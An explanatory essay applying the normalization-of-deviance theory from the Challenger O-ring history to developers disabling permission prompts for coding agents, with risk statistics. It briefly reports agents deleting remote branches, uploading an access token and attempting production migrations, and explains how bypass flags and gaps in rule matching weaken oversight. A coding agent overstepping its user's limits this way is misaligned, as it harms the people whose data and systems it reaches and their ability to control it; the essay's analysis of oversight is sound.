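# Normalization of deviance in the use of unsupervised coding agents

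## Coding agents, permission prompts and the ways to turn them off

Normalization of deviance occurs when a group comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The idea has become relevant to software development because many developers now let AI systems change files and run commands on their computers without approving each step.

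Coding agents are AI systems that edit files, run commands and call other tools to carry out a software task. Widely used ones include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Each can stop before an action and show a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve or refuse that action. Each also has settings that reduce or remove these prompts. The risk of using those settings depends on what the agent can access and what other checks on its actions remain.

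### What happens in a session

The programmer Simon Willison, in *Designing agentic loops* (2025), defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The developer types a request, and the language model answers with a tool call, a structured instruction to read a file or run a command, for example. The program around the model executes the call and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next call. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the developer stops it. A permission prompt appears before the program executes a call, while the command is shown on the screen. The program enforces this pause. Anthropic notes in its documentation that instructions to the model shape what it attempts but do not change what the program permits.

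Suppose a developer asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent reads the code that handles orders, edits several files, downloads a software package, runs the tests, fixes whatever failed and reruns them. Discount codes need a new column in the shop's database, so the agent also runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database. Finally, it pushes the work to the repository the developer shares with colleagues. A task of this size can take dozens of tool calls.

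Most of those calls go through the shell, the computer's command line. Willison points out that an agent with a shell can do anything its user could do by typing a command. If the user's terminal holds the password to the production database, which serves live customers, the agent's commands can use that password too.

### Actions that reverting the code does not undo

Developers keep their code under version control, usually with a program called git, which stores a snapshot of the project each time someone commits a change. If the agent breaks the order code, the developer can compare the files with the last commit and restore them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for allowing edits inside the project without a further check. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* likewise advises users to commit often so that they can roll back in small steps, and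 Codex recommends a read-only mode when someone opens a folder that has no version control.

Git can restore only committed files, and `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes. A database keeps its own state, so reverting a migration script that dropped a column from the production database does not bring the column back. A backup may restore the data, but not anything customers did after it was made. Leaked data is harder still to deal with, because no command can take it back from someone else's server. The owner can cancel a leaked password and issue a new one, but has no such remedy for leaked customer records.

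Anthropic keeps an internal log of sessions in which an agent went further than its user intended. In one, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel lines of work in a repository), and it deleted branches on the remote server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent attempted migrations against a production database. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions on a harm scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file on the user's own machine counts as 0, deleting rows from a production database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10.

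The harm a command can do depends partly on which system it acts on. A migration does no lasting harm on a test database that the developer can rebuild in a minute, but it may do a great deal on the production database. Often the only difference is which address and password the terminal is using. Willison therefore advises giving agents credentials for test or staging environments (copies of the real system that no customer uses), and setting a tight budget on any credential that can spend money. When he let Claude Code deploy applications to the hosting service Fly, he created a separate organization there for that one investigation, with a five-dollar limit.

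### One task under different permission settings

The most cautious arrangement is a prompt for each action, which Claude Code calls Manual mode. Commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a prompt. The program asks the developer to approve most edits, other shell commands and network requests. With the discount codes, the developer gets a prompt for each edited file, the package download, each new kind of test command, the migration and the push. The developer is the only check, so catching a mistake depends on how well they read the command. The command may not show which database a migration will change, so to catch one aimed at the wrong database, the developer has to notice or remember which password the terminal holds.

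Developers can also turn off some prompts from within the prompt itself. When Claude Code wants to run the test suite, the developer can choose between "Yes", "No", and "Yes, and don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`. The last choice saves an allow rule, a setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, such a rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository, while an approval for editing files lapses when the session ends. Developers can also write allow rules by hand. In both cases the developer decides in advance, and the program only compares the text of each new command with the saved pattern. A narrow pattern such as `git log *` permits one kind of lookup, while `git *` permits every git command, including those that discard work. A rule that allows the migration command allows it on both the test database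 and the production database.

A deny rule blocks matching commands, and an ask rule forces a prompt for them. Both take precedence over allow rules. Like allow rules, they match text, so they can miss a command written in an unusual form.

A sandbox instead limits what a command can touch after it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes this technical boundary from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, with no network access. It can therefore write the discount code and run local tests without a prompt. The package download needs the network, so Codex asks first. A migration aimed at the production server also needs the network, so it cannot go through unnoticed, whatever the command looks like. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions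 without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the reduction in prompts with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have interrupted someone.

Inside a sandbox, nobody decides on individual actions, and the operating system enforces the boundary. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command in Claude Code can still delete the project folder. OpenAI says that if an agent has full access inside a container, a common type of sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything the container holds, including credentials. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because each new tool or server a project needs requires another exception.

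In auto mode, a second model reviews actions before they run, in place of the developer. Reading files and editing within the project mostly skip this review. The tests and the package download would normally pass, but Anthropic lists production migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside servers among the actions blocked by default. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code resumes prompting the developer. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in it on every plan. Anthropic tells users that the mode does not guarantee safety and is no substitute for their own review of sensitive operations.

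Bypass mode, which many developers call YOLO mode ("you only live once"), also removes the reviewer. The agent edits, downloads, tests, migrates and pushes without anyone approving each step. In Claude Code, the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` starts this mode. Deny rules and ask rules still apply, and the program still asks before running a recognized command to remove the home directory or another critical folder. If nobody answers that prompt in the terminal within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. This check can be turned off, and it covers only the two standard removal commands, `rm` and `rmdir`, so it would not stop a migration that empties a table. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments such as containers, and states that the mode offers no protection against prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or web page steers the agent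 away from the user's task.

The other products have much the same range of settings under different names, which Cursor's *Run Modes* and OpenAI's documentation set out.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The developer, at the time | Manual | Read-only sandbox with approval on request | Allowlist mode with an empty list |
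| Allow rules | The developer, in advance | Allow rules, "don't ask again" | Rules for command prefixes | Allowlist |
| Sandbox | The operating system, within set limits | Bash sandbox | `workspace-write` (default) | Sandboxing for shell commands |
| Auto mode | A second model | Auto mode (default) | Auto-review | Auto-review (recommended default) |
| Bypass mode | Nobody | `bypassPermissions` | Full access, `--yolo` | Run Everything |

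Settings from different rows can be combined. A Codex user can turn off every prompt but keep the sandbox, so the agent works unattended but cannot leave the project folder. The `--yolo` flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Two developers who say they "run without approvals" may therefore be taking very different risks. Prompting for every action is also becoming less common as a product feature. Cursor deprecated its "Ask Every Time" mode in May 2026, and new users can reproduce it only by leaving their allowlist empty.

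### Why developers turn prompts off

The most common complaint about permission prompts is that they interrupt work. Giri and Raina (2026) write in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that when someone asked Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to fix a failing test, it used to stop for approval before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before rerunning the tests. Each prompt made sense by itself, but on longer tasks they added up, so many users turned on `trust-all-tools`, Kiro's version of bypass mode. One user had written to the company that constant approvals kill "momentum".

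Long sessions make the problem worse. An agent that could work for three hours while its user is in meetings or asleep will stop at the first prompt and wait. Trębacz and colleagues say that approval requirements often make long background sessions impossible. Willison adds that prompts undercut agents' ability to try one solution after another until something works. An agent makes far fewer attempts if a person must approve each one.

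Some developers run several agents at once, with one fixing a bug while another writes tests and a third updates old packages. Each agent produces its own prompts, about work the developer was not just looking at. Trębacz and colleagues argue that a team of agents cannot stop every few minutes for someone to approve a trivial network request.

The gains may be considerable. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests (finished sets of changes, ready for colleagues to review). Those customers chose whether to adopt the mode, so part of the difference may be due to who adopted it. Still, prompts almost certainly slow people down, and not everyone who turns them off is careless.

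Skipping a prompt is deviance only if it departs from a standard, and the companies that make coding agents no longer treat a prompt for every action as the standard. A developer who relies on auto mode or a sandbox for ordinary work is following the manufacturer's advice. Using bypass mode on a machine with real data and passwords does depart from the standard, since both Anthropic and OpenAI advise against it. In September 2025, Willison listed three options for people who want bypass mode anyway: run the agent in a sandbox, run it on someone else's computer, or take the risk and hope to catch mistakes in time. His impression was that most people take the risk.

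### A developer and two projects

The following case is invented, but every setting in it exists. In March, a developer at the online shop wants to see whether a gift-card page would look good. She creates an empty folder on her laptop, fills it with made-up products and starts Claude Code in bypass mode. The program shows a warning and asks her to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks, and she accepts. Her reasoning is sound, because the folder contains nothing of value, no password is loaded, and she will delete the whole prototype on Friday. Her rule for now is to use bypass mode only for projects where the agent can't reach anything real. Strictly speaking, she is already slightly outside Anthropic's advice, because her laptop is not an isolated environment.

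The prototype takes an afternoon. In April she uses the same flag for a small reporting tool that only her team will see. By June she uses it on the shop's actual code, on a separate branch and with a test database. The warning does not come back, because Claude Code saved her acceptance in her settings in March.

In November some customers' discount codes fail, and she cannot reproduce the fault with test data. She loads the production database password into her terminal to look at the live orders. Then she starts the agent in that terminal with the flag she has used since spring and no deny rules. The agent can now read, change or delete every order the shop has taken, and neither a person nor a second model will see a command before it runs. She never decided to drop her rule about real data, and she would probably still state it if a colleague asked. The agent finds the fault in twenty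 minutes, and the orders are intact.

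## How the Challenger analysis explains gradual acceptance of risk

Vaughan developed her theory from the Challenger disaster, which left an unusually full paper record. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had been finding heat damage on the seals in such joints for more than four years, and NASA had kept flying. Vaughan concluded that experienced people had looked at that damage and still believed the next launch was safe, and she asked how they could.

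### The O-ring decisions

Morton Thiokol, the contractor, built each booster from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, and putty shielded them from the heat. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster, chaired by William Rogers, reported that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. Any erosion of the rings was therefore a departure from the design.

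Engineers had doubts about the joint before the shuttle first flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol filled a motor case with pressurized water and found that the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, although its engineers had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster contract, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design as it was. He repeated the objection in two memos that his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. Thiokol did not believe the test showed a significant problem, and the design did not change.

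In November 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Before every launch, the contractor, Marshall and finally NASA headquarters held a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review. Nobody mentioned the erosion at the review for the third flight. A year later Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and it moved the joint to Criticality 1, the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Michael Weeks, who signed it, told the Commission that people in the program had thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

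The problem got worse in February 1984, when two joints on one flight came back with eroded rings. This time Thiokol filed a problem report and calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure. Based on this margin of about five percent, headquarters agreed to keep flying and to accept some erosion.

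A safety check contributed to the damage. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air into it to test whether it would seal, and around this time they raised the test pressure. The air blew holes in the putty, which let the hot gas through. On the first nine flights, inspectors had found only one damaged ring in a field joint (a joint that crews assembled at the launch site). After the change, they found damage on more than half of the flights. Thiokol and NASA both knew about the connection but kept the higher pressure because otherwise they could not be sure that the rings sealed.

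On January 24, 1985, the shuttle flew with its rings at 53°F, the coldest launch up to then. Soot got past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described the grease between the rings as black like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made such a leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but it called the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". The analysis ran to 18 pages at Marshall, but headquarters received a one-page chart on February 21 that left out temperature. Thiokol's bench tests that spring showed the effect of cold more clearly. At 100°F, a squeezed ring kept contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

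The worst O-ring damage before the disaster occurred on a flight in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart one of its nozzle joints in June, it found that the primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum. The backup ring had eroded as well. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement that a problem be resolved or explained before the shuttle flies. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Mulloy testified that a constraint obliged reviewers to check whether the latest damage was still within their experience and whether the earlier analysis still held. His team had concluded that putty had hidden a bad seal because the leak check used too little pressure, so it raised the pressure. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected that erosion so far beyond the calculated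 limit should have cast doubt on the calculation for the field joints too. Mulloy had put no constraint on the field joints, one of which failed on Challenger.

By then some engineers had stopped accepting the risk. On July 31, Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that without immediate action the company could lose a flight. In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told headquarters that the seals were a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system, although a task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, who drafted the request, told the Commission he did it because he was asked to. Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986. Because of that entry, which Mulloy later called an error, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's review.

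In a teleconference the evening before the launch, with freezing weather in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay. The managers looked at the temperatures of only the flights that had come back with damaged rings, saw both warm and cold ones, and found no pattern. Across all flights, rings were damaged on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. The joint temperature for Challenger was 31°F. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

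### Vaughan's explanation

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes five steps that recurred throughout this history. A signal of potential danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. For example, after erosion damaged the rings in February 1984, Thiokol filed a problem report, engineers calculated the maximum erosion, officials agreed to fly with some damage, and the shuttle launched in April.

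The sequence was dangerous because each review started from the result of the previous one. In 1981, any erosion was outside the design. After 1984, the reviewers asked whether it would stay below 0.090 inches, and by late 1985 they accepted flying after a primary ring had failed completely, on the grounds that they could explain why. People updated their idea of acceptable damage without noticing how far it had moved since 1977. Robert Hotz, another member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that when damage exceeded the expected maximum, NASA had decided it could tolerate that too, and Mulloy said this was correct. The physicist Richard Feynman, also on the Commission, compared this practice to Russian roulette.

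Vaughan also explains why so many signals did not cause alarm. Some were mixed because flights without damage occurred between those with damage. Others were weak because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur, as when Thiokol attributed the January 1985 damage to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Others became routine, as when 88 percent of flights came back with nozzle joint damage once technicians were testing those joints at the highest pressure, which made damage seem like part of how the machine worked.

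Vaughan gives three causes. The first is the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who knew the boosters best. They held on to shared assumptions despite contrary evidence. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with a single reliable ring, told investigators that he thought the joint still counted as having a backup. Several documents kept listing it that way long after NASA had changed the category. In *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan told Times Higher Education that behavior that outsiders see as deviant can become normal to people inside an organization.

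Her second cause is production pressure, which she calls a culture of production. Schedules and costs are part of every technical judgment, and nobody has to give an order to cut corners. NASA had chosen Thiokol largely for its low cost, and the request to close the O-ring problem came from a wish to clear problems that had been open for six months or more. The third cause is structural secrecy, in which an organization's division of labor keeps danger signals from people who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything. Each level of review shortened the material for the level above, which is how 18 pages became one chart. Headquarters never learned of the launch constraint, and NASA's chief engineer said afterwards that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known that the seal had no reliable backup. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Challenger Launch Decision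 Quotes*, Vaughan says that the group's shared commitment could not have produced the outcome alone, and that production pressure and structural secrecy kept the group's beliefs in place.

All of this contradicts the explanation that most people accepted after the accident. As Vaughan summarizes it, economic strain led managers to hide safety violations to keep to the schedule. According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she began by using rule violations as her test for misconduct and set out to examine the ones that the Commission had listed. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* reports her conclusion that nobody broke the rules or gambled with lives they knew to be in danger. A waiver, for instance, was a standard NASA procedure with forms and signatures, although it looks damning to outsiders. The engineers also took part in the decisions they later regretted,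 since Thiokol's own people had produced the erosion limit and recommended flying. And a manager who cared only about the schedule but expected the joint to fail would have had strong reason to stop, because losing a shuttle would ground the whole fleet.

I find this mostly persuasive, but "nobody broke the rules" is too strong.

 

NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to the program managers one level up, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, says the Commission held that the managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan's account conflicts with the claim that they had known, but it is compatible with the claim that they should have known, because people who sincerely misjudge a risk can still be at fault for it.

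The pattern recurred at NASA. In 2003, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and made a hole in its wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. Crews had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem months before the accident. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* gives Vaughan's view that both accidents were preventable, and that preventing another would require changing NASA's culture and the demands outsiders place on it.

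### Related theories and the wider evidence

Other researchers describe a similar gradual shift that does not depend on the formal reviews Vaughan studied. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed in 1997 that workers try to save effort while managers try to save money. Both pressures push everyday practice toward the boundary of safe operation, and people may discover that boundary only by crossing it. Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) examines a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq. Snook uses the term "practical drift" for the way each unit adapts the written rules to its own work. This causes no trouble until the units have to coordinate and each assumes that the others still follow the rules.

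In Sidney Dekker's account of "drift into failure", which emphasizes time and competition, each small adaptation makes the next easier to justify. This drift can be hard to see in ordinary safety statistics. Dekker and Pitzer (2015) point out in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* that industries which measure safety by the absence of minor incidents and injuries are sometimes surprised by large fatal accidents.

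Normalization of deviance has also been studied outside NASA. In *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023) searched four databases and analyzed 33 papers on high-risk industries, including health care, oil and gas, aviation, rail and nuclear power. They sorted what the papers described into seven components: loss of a sense of risk, production pressure, badly designed procedures, leadership, culture, a lack of negative consequences, and weak responses to early warnings. In their model, these components form a loop in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, the shortcut comes to look safe, and they take it again.

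Many of the examples are mundane. Clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before the anesthetic has fully worn off, to free the operating room sooner. Firefighters skip safety checks before entering a damaged building. Workers may also drop an older precaution when a new protective device arrives, because they treat the device as a solution. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 health care papers, but only three of those discussed people losing their sense of risk, compared with eight of the nine papers on energy and process industries.

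The review is better evidence that the idea is useful to many fields than that the process causes accidents. Sedlar and colleagues say that most of the papers were conceptual or reused existing data, that one person coded the papers, and that nobody has tested their model. Their search terms also selected papers whose authors already thought in terms of normalization. The review lacks a comparison with workplaces that took similar shortcuts and never had an accident. Such workplaces may be common, since one of the papers, on the oil and gas industry, states that shortcuts rarely lead to serious safety problems.

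### Applications to AI

People in software applied the concept before coding agents existed. In *Normalization of deviance* (2015), Luu argued from first-hand anecdotes that software companies routinely get used to practices that would alarm a newcomer. In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the concept to AI products. He argued that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not, particularly under prompt injection. They let that output trigger consequential actions and gradually drop human oversight because the results are usually fine. In his view, they mistake the absence of a successful attack for robust security.

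In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Willison responded that the essay addressed an old worry of his. No prompt injection had yet caused economic harm that made headlines, and he wondered whether anyone would care until one did. His worry is consistent with Vaughan's theory. As Sedlar and colleagues describe it, the cycle continues until something goes wrong or someone intervenes from outside, for example with an audit or a change in procedure.

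Rehberger was writing mainly about vendors and the organizations that use their products. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the laboratories that build the most advanced models. It draws four mechanisms from Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Two of them, production pressure and structural secrecy, come directly from Vaughan. The third is false assurance from prior success, in which each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI laboratories likewise define and run the evaluations that are meant to constrain them.

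Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the full record of a drift exists only after the disaster, so they can show conditions consistent with normalization but cannot prove that it is happening. The same evidence would also fit laboratories that are learning and adapting. To tell the two apart, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy changes follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They also concede that AI failures are harder to trace than mechanical ones, and that AI developers are much more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. However, they cite Sedlar and colleagues for "consistent evidence" of these dynamics in every sector, which overstates the support from a set of mostly conceptual papers.

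Their subject also differs from a developer who turns off permission prompts. Production pressure and false assurance apply to the developer fairly easily, but structural secrecy and oversight apply only to organizations.

### How well the theory fits coding agents

Vaughan has herself studied how her ideas spread. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, found that analogy was what carried them from sociology into public policy after the Columbia accident. An analogy with coding agents would look roughly like this:

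| Element | Shuttle boosters | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Hot gas does not reach the O-rings | Bypass mode only where the agent can reach nothing of value |
| Departure | Flying with a joint known to erode its rings | Bypass mode in a terminal that holds a production password |
| Danger signal | Soot and missing rubber after a flight | The agent deletes a remote branch or uses a credential it was not meant to use |
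| Acceptance | Readiness reviews and waivers | The developer repairs the damage and keeps the same settings |
| Group | Booster engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol | The developer, the team, and other developers whose habits they copy |

The developer at the online shop fits the first two rows but not the third. As far as she knew, nothing had gone wrong between March and November, so she had no damage to explain away. Her case is closer to the drift that Rasmussen and Snook describe. Suppose instead that in July the agent had deleted a colleague's branch on the remote server. She restores it from a local copy, works out that her request to "tidy up" was ambiguous, adds a line to the agent's instructions about leaving other people's branches alone, and carries on in bypass mode. This would follow Vaughan's full sequence, because she has noticed a signal, reviewed it and accepted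 the risk. The new instruction may well help, but the program still permits the deletion. If another branch disappears in September, she can treat it as a problem she has already reviewed.

A lone developer is not an organization, and has no contractor, readiness review or managers who shorten bad news as they pass it up. But most professional developers work with others, and even those who work alone have only part of the available knowledge about agents. Anthropic's log of sessions in which agents overstepped is internal, for example, so a developer elsewhere who sees one strange deletion has little idea how common it is. That resembles structural secrecy, although Vaughan used the term for what happens inside an organization. Sedlar and colleagues also apply normalization to individuals as well as groups. Still, most of Vaughan's explanation doesn't apply to someone who works entirely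 alone. The part that does apply, that people draw conclusions from uneventful experience, is a matter for psychology more than sociology.

It is harder to identify the standard being deviated from. NASA had written requirements for its boosters years before the first flight. With coding agents, the standard is often a vendor's default, and it may be only months old. A developer who stopped approving each action in June 2026 did so only two months before Anthropic's switch to auto mode, and it would be silly to call that deviance. Barkett and colleagues reply that a new technology has no mature standard to measure against, so common practice becomes the baseline, and people don't recognize practices that would otherwise look deviant. This is plausible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because any change in practice can then count as drift from a standard that ought to have existed.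 It is safer to use the term only where someone can point to a rule that was already in force. The vendors' advice against bypass mode on machines with real data is one such rule, and the shop developer's own rule about real data is another.

Another difference is that technicians could take a booster apart and measure the missing rubber in thousandths of an inch, whereas developers have no comparable measure of how close a session came to disaster. An agent that left the production database alone may have been well designed, or it may never have had a reason to connect to it. Barkett and colleagues answer that poor visibility makes matters worse because people cannot correct problems they cannot see. That is a good reason to worry about agents, but it does not support the analogy, because people cannot get used to warnings they never notice.

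A better reply is that the two cases differ less than they seem to. A log of a coding agent's commands can show which database a migration changed, even if nobody can say why the model ran it. The O-ring evidence was less clear at the time than it looks now. NASA lost the boosters from the fourth flight at sea and so never inspected them, and engineers argued for years about how far the joint opened. The existing measurements were enough to show the effect of cold, but on the night before the launch the managers looked only at the flights that had come back damaged.

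## What a run of sessions without an incident does and does not show

By November, the shop developer had used bypass mode for eight months without noticing any harm. This was some evidence that the agent was not very unreliable, because a very unreliable agent would probably have done visible damage by then. How much the record could rule out depends on how many sessions she ran, whether they resembled the next one, and whether she would have noticed harm. Experiments also suggest that such records reassure people more than they should.

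### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance p of causing harm in every session, and that harm in one session makes harm in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that one session is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the streak, statisticians usually ask which p would make the streak only 5 percent likely:

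(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is p ≈ 3/n. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explains this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30.

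A developer who runs three sessions every working day completes about 750 in a year. If all of them are clean, the 95 percent upper bound on the incident rate is 3/750, or 0.4 percent per session. The true rate may be far lower, but the streak can't show that. To bring the bound down to 1 in 2,000, she would need 6,000 clean sessions, or eight years' worth.

Before Challenger, space shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. According to Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Twenty-four flights without a loss had a 79 percent chance of occurring if the engineers were right and were almost certain if the managers were. The record therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer one estimate to the other, although they differed by a factor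 of a thousand.

In the findings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Feynman used a comparison with Russian roulette to criticize people who drew comfort from a record of safe flights. After a safe return, they assumed the next flight was less risky and lowered their standards a little. In his own appendix, he wrote that a safe first shot is "little comfort for the next".

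If a revolver is known to hold one bullet and the player spins the cylinder before each shot, the chance of death stays at one in six however many shots have been safe. But someone who does not know whether the gun is loaded learns from safe shots. If they start out thinking that loaded and empty are equally likely, the chance that it is loaded should fall to 45 percent after one safe shot and to about 2.5 percent after twenty. Developers are closer to this second position, since nobody knows an agent's true failure rate. NASA, by contrast, already knew from the erosion that something was wrong with the joint.

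### One developer and a team of twenty

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent causes harm in 1 session out of 2,000. The chance that a developer gets through a year of 750 sessions without an incident is then 0.9995^750, or about 69 percent, so most developers who take this risk for a year will have a clean record.

Twenty such developers run 15,000 sessions between them in a year and should expect seven or eight incidents. About 14 of them will have seen none, but the chance that the whole team has no incidents that year is less than 1 in 1,000.

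| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of such a streak if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 93% |
| 750 | 0.4% | 69% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 0.06% |

The 14 are right about what happened to them, and each could correctly calculate a bound of 0.4 percent. They would be wrong only if they concluded from a clean record that the incident rate is zero. Someone who pools the team's records and finds seven incidents can estimate the rate at about 1 in 2,100 sessions, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1 in 5,300 to 1 in 1,000. But a new colleague who asks one team member at random whether bypass mode is safe will probably hear that nothing has ever gone wrong. To correct that impression, the team has to collect incident reports, which is one of the remedies for drift.

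### When a check is worth its cost

A developer could accept a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 if the failures were cheap. Let p be the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action in a session, d the chance that a check would catch it, L the loss if it goes through, and c the cost of checking for one session. Checking prevents an average loss of p × d × L, so skipping the check pays if

p × d × L < c

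If reading prompts takes five minutes per session and the developer's time costs $100 an hour, c is about $8.33. With p at 1 in 2,000 and a check that catches everything (d = 1), the break-even loss is $8.33 × 2,000, or about $16,700. These inputs are illustrative, and a team can substitute its own.

For the team of twenty, checking costs about $125,000 a year and prevents seven or eight incidents. If each incident costs $50,000, skipping the checks saves $125,000 but adds an expected loss of $375,000. Yet the typical developer saves about $6,250 worth of time and sees no loss, so their own experience favors skipping the check even when doing so loses the team money.

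People who read prompts do not catch everything, however. With d at 0.136, a catch rate discussed in the next section, the break-even loss rises to about $122,500. A less effective check is therefore easier to justify skipping, but that does not make the work safe. If an incident would cost $100,000, the agent's expected damage is $50 per session, and the check prevents only $6.80 of it. That is less than the check costs, but the remaining $43.20 is a good reason to look for better protection, such as a sandbox or a test database. The rule is also based only on averages, so a company that could not survive the loss should be more cautious than the rule requires.

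Choosing p is the hard part. A cautious developer might use the upper bound of 0.4 percent, which would lower the break-even loss with a perfect check to about $2,100. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in further decisions. It proposes a Bayesian approach instead, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a description of which rates seemed plausible before the streak, and updates it with the data.

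Priors designed to express ignorance can support conflicting decisions. After 750 clean sessions, a prior that treats every incident rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 in 752, which puts the break-even loss at about $6,300. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1 in 1,502 and a break-even loss of about $12,500. Suppose instead that the developer knows of other teams' incidents, starts from an estimate of 1 in 2,000, and gives it as much weight as 2,000 sessions of her own. Her clean year then moves the estimate only to 1 in 2,750, and the break-even loss from $16,700 to $22,900. A year without an incident is some evidence of safety, but it does not justify giving the agent access to a database worth millions.

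*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people add several bounds together. A developer with 750 clean sessions in bypass mode could calculate a bound of 0.4 percent each for deletions, leaks and runaway spending, for a total of 1.2 percent. But she saw no harm of any kind, so the bound for all three together is still 0.4 percent. Comparing bounds can also mislead. If she had another 75 clean sessions in auto mode, the bound for that mode would be 4 percent, ten times the bound for bypass mode, only because she had used it less.

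### What breaks the inference

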